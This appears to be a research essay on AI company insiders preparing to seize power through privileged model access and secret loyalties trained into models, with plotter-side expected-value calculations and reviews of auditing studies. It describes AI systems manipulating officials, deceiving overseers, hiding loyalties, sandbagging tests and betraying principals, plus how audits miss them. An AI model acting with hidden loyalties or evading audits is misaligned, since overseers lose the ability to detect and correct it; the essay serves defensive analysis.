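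When the story appeared online, one commenter objected that such gentle pressure would not achieve much. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that it could multiply the executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. That would raise a 1 per cent chance to about 9 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to about 53 per cent. The commenter thought the starting chance was so small that the plan would still be unlikely to succeed, and doubted that even TikTok, a few years earlier, could have put a candidate friendly to Beijing in power. It is hard to shift the balance of power greatly without the losers noticing, so the AI would need a large cover-up, which is a much less subtle plan.

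Several people replied that Agent-5 is millions of copies acting together. Kastner added that it could tailor its nudges to what it had learned about each person, and that people already get many of their opinions from social media. Another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as far beyond any human at politics by December 2027. The commenter had overlooked this and conceded that such a system would more likely than not succeed at manipulation.

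Kastner tentatively thought that a weaker AI might be enough if it had the skill of the best human politicians, knew what everyone involved wanted, and could coordinate its influence on all of them. Kastner also stressed that the executive starts with power and prestige and might have risen some way by luck and political talent. The commenter answered that if the executive already had a one-in-ten chance without any secret loyalty, the loyalty would matter much less to the story, and that chance would be alarming enough by itself.

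Another participant noted that there is a good deal of research on influencing large groups but little evidence that an AI could get a chosen individual to do a particular thing. The plot requires both kinds of influence. Slanted news feeds might help elect a president, but merging the country's AI projects takes a specific order from the president already in office. However, a reader suggested that an AI inside a company could steer its leaders just by biasing the experiments they rely on, and that events such as the 2023 OpenAI board crisis may have been close enough for a small push to change the outcome.

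Nobody in this exchange had evidence about the kind of AI systems in dispute, but the concession does show how capable those systems would have to be for the plot to work. It is still a guess whether influence alone would be enough with an AI only as good as the best human politicians.

The obvious alternative is to seize power by force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety think, though the essay is about AI systems that escape control, not executives. An earlier draft of the 2025 story ended in a military coup. Kastner dropped that ending, reasoning that an AI able to defeat an army with robots could probably do something less heavy-handed.

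The gentler method can also reduce the loss from failure. If an influence campaign fails without being discovered, the executive keeps his company and his fortune. If he lost only 10 that way, against a gain of 100 from success, he would need about a 9 per cent chance of success, rather than 50 per cent, to justify the attempt. Even the sceptical commenter's multiplier could raise a starting chance of 1 per cent to that level. The lower threshold holds only while the hidden loyalty remains undiscovered, and every intervention gives someone another chance to find it.

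### No clear moment of choice

The holder of a real option can still decide whether to use it, and in August the executive tells himself that he has put off deciding whether to take over. It is hard to say when he does decide. One of the four assumptions is that he "decides to take over when the opportunity presents itself", but the only such decision in the narrative is the decision to prepare.

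The AI begins to use its position before the executive asks it to. When members of the new committee consider taking more power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 then passes its loyalty to the executive on to Agent-5. The AI's goal is to advance the executive's interests, and it doesn't need an instruction each time it sees a way to do so. In this respect it differs from an ordinary investment option, which does nothing until its holder exercises it.

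In early 2028 he and Agent-5 decide to remove the rival American projects sooner rather than later, because the rivals' AIs limit what Agent-5 can do without giving itself away. A footnote adds that he may have other misdeeds he would not want rival AIs to find. This decision is the best candidate for the moment he exercises the option, and its purpose is partly concealment, so protecting the option has become a reason to take power from other people. The method is lobbying, which companies do all the time.

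By the end of the scenario, the chief executive could probably stage a coup but sees no need for one. He replaces the elected president's advisers with people loyal to himself and rules through the president. Rose Hadshar described a similar situation to 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, but a handful of people decide the political questions that matter. People living under such an arrangement, perhaps including the person in charge, could not easily say when it began.

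The earlier calculation treated M, the insider's aversion to the acts that a seizure requires, as a single quantity that he weighs before an attempt. But if the attempt is spread across a lobbying campaign, some flattering publicity and a few appointments, he may never face an act that repels him enough to stop. The calculation also treated V, the gain from success, as fixed. In the scenario, the executive values success more as he becomes more popular, until he believes that he has a special destiny to lead humanity. Someone who prepares now and plans to decide later may therefore want different things by the time they decide.

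Drift isn't inevitable, since the executive would have faced a definite decision with the discarded coup, or with a loyalty that did nothing until he gave an order. But the process can also start without a plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without proper oversight, some of them could eventually begin to use it for personal power.

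OpenAI's founders worried about anyone having the option to seize power, as well as about anyone using it. According to court documents quoted by the AI Futures Project, Ilya Sutskever argued in an email against any arrangement under which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". He objected to anyone having that choice, without accusing anyone of wanting to become a dictator.

### What a story can support

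Kastner set out to write a scenario in which the executive succeeds, so the executive's escape from discovery is not evidence of how likely exposure really is. Kastner could just as easily have written one in which an employee reports the strange request for access in August. The detail can also mislead, because a specific sequence of events is often more convincing than a general claim, even though each event the plot requires makes the whole less probable. If the four assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all four hold would be one in sixteen.

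*AI Integrity* cites the story in its account of executives, near a reference to the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. The scandals are evidence of how company leaders have behaved. The story describes a possible mechanism by which someone could have a reason to prepare without having decided to seize anything. This shows that the idea is coherent, but it isn't evidence that such preparation is likely.

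Scenarios are more useful for finding out which conditions a danger depends on. The think tank CFG intends its own as starting points for policymakers to stress-test their plans. This scenario can be tested by removing one condition at a time. If every available model kept records, the executive would have to confide in a person in July. If the executive's company did not have a commanding lead, rivals' AIs might be strong enough to find the loyalty in 2028. Kastner concludes that a suitably concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this should be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

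Parts of the parent scenario can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The executive's part of the story cannot be graded this way, because until well into 2028 outsiders would have little way to tell whether a company's head had made any of these preparations.

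## Keeping privileged access to unrestricted models

The chief executive in the 2025 scenario needed a helpful-only model before he could plan anything, and he already had one. Many jobs at an AI company come with access to models that outsiders cannot use, so an insider can have that access for years without breaking a rule or meaning any harm. Someone who wants to keep the option of seizing power only has to keep this access. Its value to them depends on how many honest people have the same access and how long it stays useful.

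### Who has access, and why

AI companies usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff first, and they used it for research, model training and security work. The company also assessed a version "with reduced refusals". In April 2025, Forethought wrote that employees at leading companies could use helpful-only models, and that the public received more restricted versions some months later.

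Staff can also do more with a model than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that companies meter and log customers' use, while internal users can rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines and connect it to other tools. Internal users can also have AI systems direct other AI systems with very little human oversight.

Some people have good reasons to use a model without its safeguards. Testers cannot find out how dangerous a model is if a filter blocks every dangerous request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators and some early partners get models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards, for testing and defensive work. These safeguards include classifiers, separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A model without classifiers may still refuse requests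 because of its training, so it is not necessarily helpful-only.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of this kind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes two measures of Model 2's lead. On a test made from research problems that Anthropic had already solved, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, the strongest model that selected outsiders could use. On a broader index of capabilities, it was only about a month of progress ahead, though thezvi suspects that this is an underestimate.

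Accounts of the gap had become more dramatic by November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the sources said, these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. One proposal was to give outsiders scientific or business products built on the best models, but not the models themselves.

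OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The debate is about models that might escape control or do harm when customers use them. But if companies stopped releasing these models, only the staff of a few companies would have access to the strongest AI in the world. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned in April 2025 that companies might withhold models for strategic and commercial reasons, and they can now also cite safety, which is a more respectable reason.

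### What companies record

Anthropic has published more about its internal monitoring than it had to. According to passages thezvi quotes from its August 2026 report, automated monitors check the work of "most internal users", reading some kinds of traffic in full and sampling others. Researchers then review a small number of suspicious cases each week. The company logs most of the use that the monitors miss. The monitors mainly look for a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or weakens the company's security. A model could easily help a dishonest executive faithfully without doing any of these things.

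*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it created deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the damage. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but cannot confirm this without a record. Similarly, if an executive had unlogged access and gave an innocent account of how they had used it, nobody could later prove or disprove that account.

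Looser access can also spread by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled the biological-weapons filters for roughly 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. It also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

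By the end of August, the company had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AIs. According to thezvi, it is still some way from doing this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model). These measures help against theft or escape, but they do not determine which employees may use the model.

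Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of the August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. It also redacted its caveats on six of the ten security controls it listed for model weights. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls would work against a senior insider. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that governments and the public lack basic visibility into how companies use AI internally. They therefore cannot tell how common unlogged access is among honest executives, which they would need to know before treating it as suspicious.

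### How suspicious is access?

The deniability of a step depends on how much more likely a plotter is to take it than an honest person in the same job. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(step | plotting) / P(step | honest).

After an observer sees someone take the step, the odds that the person is plotting are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observer learns nothing about whether the person is plotting. The higher the ratio, the harder it is to pass the step off as innocent.

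Suppose that 1 per cent of leaders are plotting, and that all of the plotters and 80 per cent of the honest leaders keep privileged access. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Out of 1,000 leaders, 10 plotters and 792 honest leaders have access, so learning that a leader has it raises the probability that they are plotting from 1 per cent to 10 / 802, or about 1.2 per cent, which is too small an increase for any sensible investigator to act on.

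Suppose instead that half of plotters take some other step, which only one honest leader in a thousand would take. Plotters are then 500 times as likely as honest leaders to take it. Out of 100,000 leaders, 500 plotters and 99 honest people take this step, so the chance that someone who takes it is a plotter is about 83 per cent. That would justify an investigation, although about one in six of the suspects would be innocent. The chance also depends on how rare plotters are, and would be just 33 per cent if one leader in a thousand were plotting instead of one in a hundred.

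These figures are invented, but they show that the deniability of access depends mostly on what honest people do. If 95 per cent of honest leaders gave up unlogged access and every plotter kept it, plotters would be 20 times as likely as honest leaders to have it, and keeping it would raise suspicion to about 17 per cent. Plotters would probably notice the change, and some would give up the access too. If half of them did, suspicion of those who kept it would reach only 9 per cent, but the other half would have lost something useful. A company can therefore make this kind of preparation harder just by making it normal for leaders to give up unlogged access.

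Several mildly suspicious steps can also be strong evidence together. Three steps with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, which would raise suspicion from 1 per cent to 56 per cent. This holds only if honest leaders who take one of the steps are no more likely than other honest leaders to take the rest, and in practice they often will be. Worry about lawsuits alone might lead an executive to ask for a private account, an exemption from logging and quick deletion of records. An investigator who multiplied the three ratios would be counting much of the same evidence three times.

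An insider's requests to a model are far more revealing than their access to it. Hardly any honest executive would ask for a plan to take control of the government, so a log of that request would be very strong evidence of a plot. Keeping privileged access, the first preparatory step, carries little risk largely because, without such a log, someone who discovers the access still can't tell what it is for.

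### Why access has to be renewed

A company can withdraw access at any time. In April 2026 some contractors at Anthropic's data suppliers obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. A company can withdraw access from its own staff just as easily. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had resumed limited internal use of a model after safety failures, with controls that were deliberately strict at first. Insiders also lose access when they resign or are dismissed. Chief executives have more protection than researchers, but boards do sometimes remove them.

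Even if an insider keeps their access, a particular model will soon stop giving them an advantage. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. This is one blogger's opinion and comes with no measurements, but a would-be usurper does lose their advantage once everyone else has a model as good as theirs.

The option model can show how quickly this matters. With the earlier figures, an unprepared insider has a 55 per cent chance of success in a favourable opening, and waiting is worth 1.0. Suppose that today's best internal model would raise the chance of success to 75 per cent, that the rest of the world halves this advantage every six months, and that the insider has a 20 per cent chance of losing access each year. The last two columns give what access adds to the value of waiting:

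| Years until the opening | Chance of still having access | Access to today's model only | Access to each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 51% | less than 0.1 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes that the company stays equally far ahead. Most of the value then comes from being among the first to use whatever the company builds next, which an insider can do by staying in the job. Ordinary access renews automatically, and the renewal looks normal. But each renewal of special access, such as an exemption from monitoring, gives someone a chance to refuse or to ask why the insider still needs it.

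A company could not revoke access to a stolen copy of a model, but the copy would go out of date and the theft would have no innocent explanation. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model weights. However, it does not claim that its protections would stop a sophisticated insider, and it says that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

How quickly access loses value could change. If companies stopped releasing their best models, the public would take longer to catch up, but rival companies would not. A lead of a few months would also matter more once AI speeds up research, as Cotra noted of the race between companies.

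### Is access alone enough to count as preparation?

It seems odd to call access to unrestricted models preparation for a coup when thousands of employees have it. None of them could take over a country with it, and if one tried, the others could use the same models to help stop them. Forethought accepts much of this. It argues that different groups would keep one another in check if everyone had access to the most dangerous capabilities, and it is worried about access that only a few people have.

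Models are no longer weak in every relevant field. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced threat actors. But helping someone cause serious harm is very different from helping them govern a country whose people don't want them. The reports in Axios give plotters another reason for caution, because if the companies' own researchers struggle to control their strongest models, an executive could hardly count on one to carry out a secret plan faithfully.

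A small advantage could still matter because ordinary access is so easy to keep. Raising an insider's chance of success in a favourable opening from 55 to 60 per cent would double the value of waiting from 1.0 to 2.0, with almost no added risk of exposure. An increase from 40 to 45 per cent would add no value, because the insider still would not make the attempt.

Privileged access normally involves a trade-off between deniability and usefulness. Access is easy to explain when many honest people have it, but then it gives little advantage. Exclusive access is more powerful, but an executive who demands it stands out. This trade-off disappears if a company has an honest reason to restrict a model to a handful of people. An executive who reserved a dangerous model for a few senior staff might be acting responsibly, and most honest executives might do the same. The likelihood ratio would then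 stay close to 1 even though the access had become much more valuable. This is my main worry about the proposal to keep the best models internal, although its motives are reasonable. Forethought expects companies to tighten access for ordinary employees as models become more dangerous, but doubts that the same limits will apply to chief executives.

Forethought worries about exclusive access mainly because it would make a hidden loyalty easier to create without witnesses. It could also let an executive conceal how capable the company's models had become. Neither is fully possible with the models that Anthropic described in August. The company judged that they could not replace its whole research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on the test of past research problems, well short of the roughly 85 per cent that Anthropic thinks would indicate a model that could. An insider who wanted to tamper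 with a model would still have to do so among colleagues who understand the work.

Both sides are right about different periods. Access gives an insider little advantage while many people share it and human researchers are still needed. It matters much more if those researchers leave and the insider keeps access. An insider who expects this has a reason to hold on to access now, even if it has no immediate use.

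In the option model, access affects the chance that an insider who waits will still be able to prepare when an opening appears. Preparing at once was worth 3.7. For an insider who puts that chance at only 30 per cent, waiting is worth about 2.4, so taking the riskier steps now is the better choice. With secure access and a chance of 80 per cent, waiting is worth 4.6. That insider does better to do nothing suspicious until an opening appears, so colleagues would have nothing to find before then.

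## Secret loyalties trained into models

An insider can keep privileged access with little effort or risk, but loses it when the company withdraws it. A secret loyalty is part of the model, so it lasts as long as anyone stores a copy. It could do far more than access for someone planning to seize power, but it is riskier and harder to maintain, because every copy is evidence and the model has to stay loyal until that person needs it.

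### When a loyalty acts, and how freely

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways these loyalties vary, taken from a paper by Kwon and colleagues. The first is how often the loyalty affects the model's behavior. The model might act on it only when a particular signal appears, or it might check every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The second is how much discretion the model has. It might always take one action fixed in advance, or it might choose whatever would best serve the principal at the time.

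A loyalty that makes a model do one fixed thing when it receives a signal resembles an ordinary option, because nothing happens until the insider decides. But the insider has to guess, perhaps years ahead, what a seizure of power will require. A loyalty that is always active and leaves the model free to choose what to do removes the need to guess, but the model also doesn't wait for the insider's decision. The AIs in the 2025 scenario began to help the chief executive before he asked, and somebody might notice each time a model acts on its loyalty.

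*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already built narrow loyalties into freely available models, and that some of these models passed audits that relied on questioning them. It is not yet known whether anyone can build broad, self-directed loyalties. *AI Integrity* concluded that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody else, but said they might soon gain them.

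Even a perfectly loyal model would not by itself give a plotter control of the armed forces. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only a tenth of a country's military AI systems, provided that the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But a general-purpose model would probably not control the drones and robots directly. The armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the loyal model would have to help design them so that its principal controlled them all. Military contractors would review those designs, and security staff already worry about Chinese tampering. Davidson thinks it might be impossible to secure control this way. The 80 per cent chance of success in the base example is therefore on the high side.

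### What auditors have found

In early 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Techzine reported that the successful teams interpreted the model's internal activity, manipulated its prompts and analysed its training data.

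One team's failure proves little about what auditors can find through conversation alone. But it is consistent with an insider having more to fear from colleagues, who may have the model's weights and records of its training, than from members of the public, who can only talk to it.

AI systems can now do some of this work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that solved the same exercise in 13 per cent of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal activity were again crucial. The researchers had also used this exercise while developing the investigator, so the results may overstate its ability.

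*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors did much worse. One team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities by performing worse in tests than they could, and three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Hidden ability is a different problem from hidden loyalty, but if auditors often accuse harmless models, an insider whose model attracts suspicion can point to those mistakes.

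Auditors did better against models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of them. A company that reads only an audit's summary could therefore miss a loyalty that its software had already found.

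In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was an actual secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Another was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, which is close to a loyalty that depends on who is asking. An automated auditor that could only converse with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts, compared with 58 per cent when it had the best additional tool. On the group of models hardest to audit, it averaged 22 per cent across all the tools.

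These rates are high for someone who has to live with the risk, even if they look low. A hidden loyalty has no good innocent explanation, so suppose exposure is as bad as a failed coup (D = 100). In the base example, preparing is then worthwhile only if the total chance of exposure is below about 5.7 per cent, and it is better than waiting unprepared only if that chance is below about 4.7 per cent. The lowest of the three rates is about four times the 5.7 per cent limit.

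A real audit would differ from *AuditBench* in ways that help the insider. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right, and every model had something to find. A company auditing its own model would not know whether it had anything to find, and would have to tell a correct guess from nine wrong ones. It might not run an audit at all, or its chief executive might influence who runs it. But the auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. An insider would also have to predict how good auditors will become for as long as the option stays open.

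### Accidents as cover

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's information about its own origins. This explanation is plausible, because a model with information about who made it might use its owner's opinions as a guide to what it should say, even if nobody trained it to.

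Unintended dispositions like this give some cover to planted ones. An executive whose model turned out to favour them could also say that nobody intended it, and the credibility of that claim would depend on how often honest training produces such favouritism. The excuse would work best for famous people, who appear often in training data, and much less well for an obscure engineer. Grok's searches were visible in its reasoning, but a loyalty that appeared only when nobody was checking would look deliberate.

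Passing off a secret loyalty as an accident protects the insider better than it protects the option to seize power later. Suppose that a believable excuse reduces the penalty for exposure from 100 to 10. In the base example, this raises the value of preparing from 0.7 to 5.2. But a company that believes the excuse will still want to remove the loyalty, and an executive who argued for leaving it in place would make the excuse much less believable. The insider would escape punishment but have to start again under closer watch.

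A model can come to defer to its owner by accident, so its deference is weak evidence that anyone planted it. But if a model did better work for one named person, or withheld information from that person's rivals, investigators would have reason to ask who had wanted this. An auditor can test for such favouritism by giving a model the same task many times, changing only the name of the person who benefits, and checking whether the quality of the work changes.

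### Evidence that outlasts the plan

An insider has to worry about future tests as well as present ones. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of a company that trains a secret loyalty into a model and passes every check. Five years later, someone discovers the loyalty by running a newly invented test on a stored copy of the weights. Records of the training data may also survive, and employees may run deeper tests than the plotter expected. In 2025 Davidson thought it would be very hard to get away with this, partly because models were still so erratic. Superintelligent systems could probably work out how, but for most of the time before they exist, a careful plotter might keep concluding that the risk of being caught was too high.

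The earlier example of lasting exposure assumed a 3 per cent chance of discovery each year and a penalty of 40, and preparing stayed worthwhile for four years. For a loyalty with no innocent explanation, D = 100, and the value of holding the option for n years is

6 × 0.97ⁿ − 100 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) = 106 × 0.97ⁿ − 100.

This is +2.8 for one year and −0.3 for two years. If better tests double the chance of discovery in the second year, the two-year figure falls to −3.3. An insider would therefore want to plant a loyalty shortly before using it, which is also when a company developing very powerful models has the most reason to watch its staff.

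The penalty for planting a secret loyalty might well be severe. Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Onni Aarne, expects that a researcher caught doing so will lose their job, face prosecution or never work at a leading AI company again. An insider who gave up the plan would still risk being caught, whereas someone who seized power could stop the investigation.

The loyalty may fade even while evidence of it remains, because companies keep training their models after release, and this can weaken or erase what earlier training put there. Erasing it may take little training. In the British game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of models that had been hiding it. Loyalties may not be as easy to remove, since they are harder to describe and nobody would know how to correct them by example. But the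 result shows that a company can sometimes remove a hidden disposition without having detected it.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training erases the loyalty before an opening arrives, leaving the insider no better placed than someone who never prepared. An attempt in favourable conditions would then be worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, and the value of preparing would fall from 3.7 to 2.3, using the original penalty of 40. Replacement is a greater problem than erasure. Companies release new models every few months, so a loyalty in this year's model is of little use in three years unless it carries over to later models, and each transfer leaves fresh evidence. The insider also needs to test whether the loyalty is still there, and the test could reveal it to someone else.

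### Are planted loyalties easier to fight than misalignment?

Banerjee also argues that companies should find it easier to defend against secret loyalties than against misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals that nobody intended. Banerjee gives five reasons, most of which follow from the fact that a person deliberately plants a secret loyalty.

The person a model is secretly loyal to must have a stake in the outcome and some means of tampering with the model, so there are few suspects. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people and offices, such as senior officials of a few states and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider is included. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them, but they cannot list all the strange goals that a misaligned model might have. They would therefore test first for loyalty to the insiders with the greatest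 power to plant one.

Testing many names produces false alarms. If a test wrongly reports a loyalty 1 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, testing 25 names has a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing 2,000 names would produce about 20. The short list is manageable, but a junior researcher flagged on the long one could reasonably object that the test had also flagged many innocent people.

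Banerjee expects that planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too difficult for one researcher, who will have to ask an AI system to do it. The request must be clear enough for the system to act on, so a company can look for the plot in what its staff write to its models, which is easier than reading the thoughts of a superhuman AI. This requires logs of what staff write, and the gaps that Anthropic found in its own monitoring in 2026 show that even a company that tries to keep them may not have them.

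A company that traces a secret loyalty to an employee can dismiss them, retrain the model and be fairly confident that the new version is clean. Replacing a misaligned model with a newly trained one may produce the same problem again, because the cause lies in the training. Dismissing the employee gives less assurance if they were working for a state, which can send another agent.

Models from rival companies can provide a further check. If one company's model is secretly loyal to its chief executive, other companies' models probably aren't, so a government could have several of them do the same work and compare the results. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect every company's models at once. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, and no other model would then be good enough to check the leading model's work. A secret loyalty would also be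 most useful to a plotter in that situation.

Banerjee's remaining reason, and the most tentative, is that a procedure for planting loyalties might also provide a way to detect them. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could repeat the procedure on their own model and learn what traces it leaves. The attacker will usually want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, which means some test for it must exist.

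Planted loyalties may be harder to fight in some respects than bad goals that training produces by accident, because a human plotter can study the auditors' methods and keep trying until the tests find nothing. None of the research exercises shows how auditors would fare against a senior executive who knew their plans and could cut their budget. But unlike a training process, a person keeping this option open can be frightened off, above all because a single discovery is likely to end both the plan and their career.

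### Could the model betray its principal?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection with Davidson. A company that succeeds in making a model secretly loyal has shown that a model can pursue a goal while hiding it from everyone who tests it. Its leaders should then worry that the model is also hiding a goal from them, and that it will keep power for itself after helping them take it.

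Davidson was not convinced. Being able to deceive is different from wanting to, and the company might have good evidence that its model did not want to. The model might not even be able to deceive the company, since a model coached to pass outside auditors' tests might still fail a more sophisticated internal test it had not been coached for. Davidson also expects planted loyalties to become feasible before models can scheme successfully on their own, because a million clever AI systems working on the problem could prepare a model far better than it could prepare itself.

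Filan replied that the plotter would need to be very sure of the model's loyalty. The head of an AI company who was 95 per cent confident would still be taking a one-in-20 chance of bringing about an AI takeover, which is a lot to risk because such people seem to have comfortable lives.

The option formula can show how much the risk of betrayal reduces the value of preparing. In the base example, an attempt in favourable conditions succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent chance of betrayal lowers this to 76 per cent, which reduces the value of the attempt from 60 to 52 and the value of preparing from 3.7 to 2.9. The value of preparing drops below that of waiting unprepared when the chance of betrayal is about 18 per cent, and reaches zero at about 24 per cent.

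These figures assume that betrayal costs the insider no more than an ordinary failure. It could cost much more, since a failed plotter goes to prison but a hostile AI might kill everyone the plotter cares about. If b is the chance of betrayal and B the loss it brings, an attempt in favourable conditions is worth 60(1 − b) − bB:

| Loss from betrayal B | Value of preparing if b = 0.5% | Value of preparing if b = 5% | Value reaches zero at |
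|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +3.6 | +2.9 | b = 24% |
| 400 | +3.5 | +1.5 | b = 8.5% |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | −1.3 | b = 3.7% |

Filan's figure, a one in 20 risk of betrayal, is enough to deter someone who thinks betrayal would be ten times worse than a failed coup. A risk of one in 200 would deter hardly anyone. Davidson pointed out that a company might estimate the risk at either figure when it decides to release a model for ordinary reasons, so it would already have accepted the danger. Davidson could not see why training the model to be loyal to someone would make it more likely to have a hostile goal of its own, though the training would certainly teach it a lot about deception.

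If a misaligned model would have ruined the insider anyway, its betrayal adds nothing to what they stand to lose. The attempt is then worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 and preparing is worth 3.4, only slightly less than with a perfectly reliable model. Filan answered that, besides planting the loyalty, the plotter has to spread the model more widely than the company otherwise would, which gives a misaligned model more power. Davidson had not considered this and agreed it was a good point. A plotter would need to get the model into the armed forces before rival companies did the same with theirs, and a leader who feared misalignment would hesitate to do so. But Davidson expects companies to push their models everywhere anyway, and Filan accepted that deploying a model 20 per cent more widely would probably not be decisive.

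The main question is therefore how much company leaders fear their own models. Even a model that wasn't seeking power for itself could fail a plotter. It might refuse on ethical grounds to help with a seizure, and the plotter might discover this only when the attempt failed. Training for loyalty might prevent such a refusal, but the plotter would have to confirm this with the kind of tests that often missed hidden behaviour in the research exercises.

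Fear of betrayal would do little to deter someone with boundless ambitions. With V = 10,000 and the other numbers from the base example, preparing is still worth about +65 when the chance of betrayal is 90 per cent and the loss from betrayal is 100. If such a person is wrong about the model, they and everyone else could lose everything.

### A weakness that others can use

A model's secret loyalty can also end up serving someone other than its intended principal. A precedent from cryptography is Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers that NIST, the American standards agency, approved in 2006 with the support of the National Security Agency. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict.

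Dual_EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. The generator keeps a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to produce the next secret number. Anyone can see P and Q, but working out how they are related is practically impossible. Somebody who chose the constants, however, could have arranged in advance that P = dQ for a number d known only to them. They could then take an output and calculate

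d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

which gives the next secret number and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards. (The generator discards a few digits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.)

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of using it. The suspected weakness had a possible innocent explanation, and nobody could prove from the constants alone that anyone had d. NIST left the standard in place and advised against using Dual_EC only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It withdrew Dual_EC the following year.

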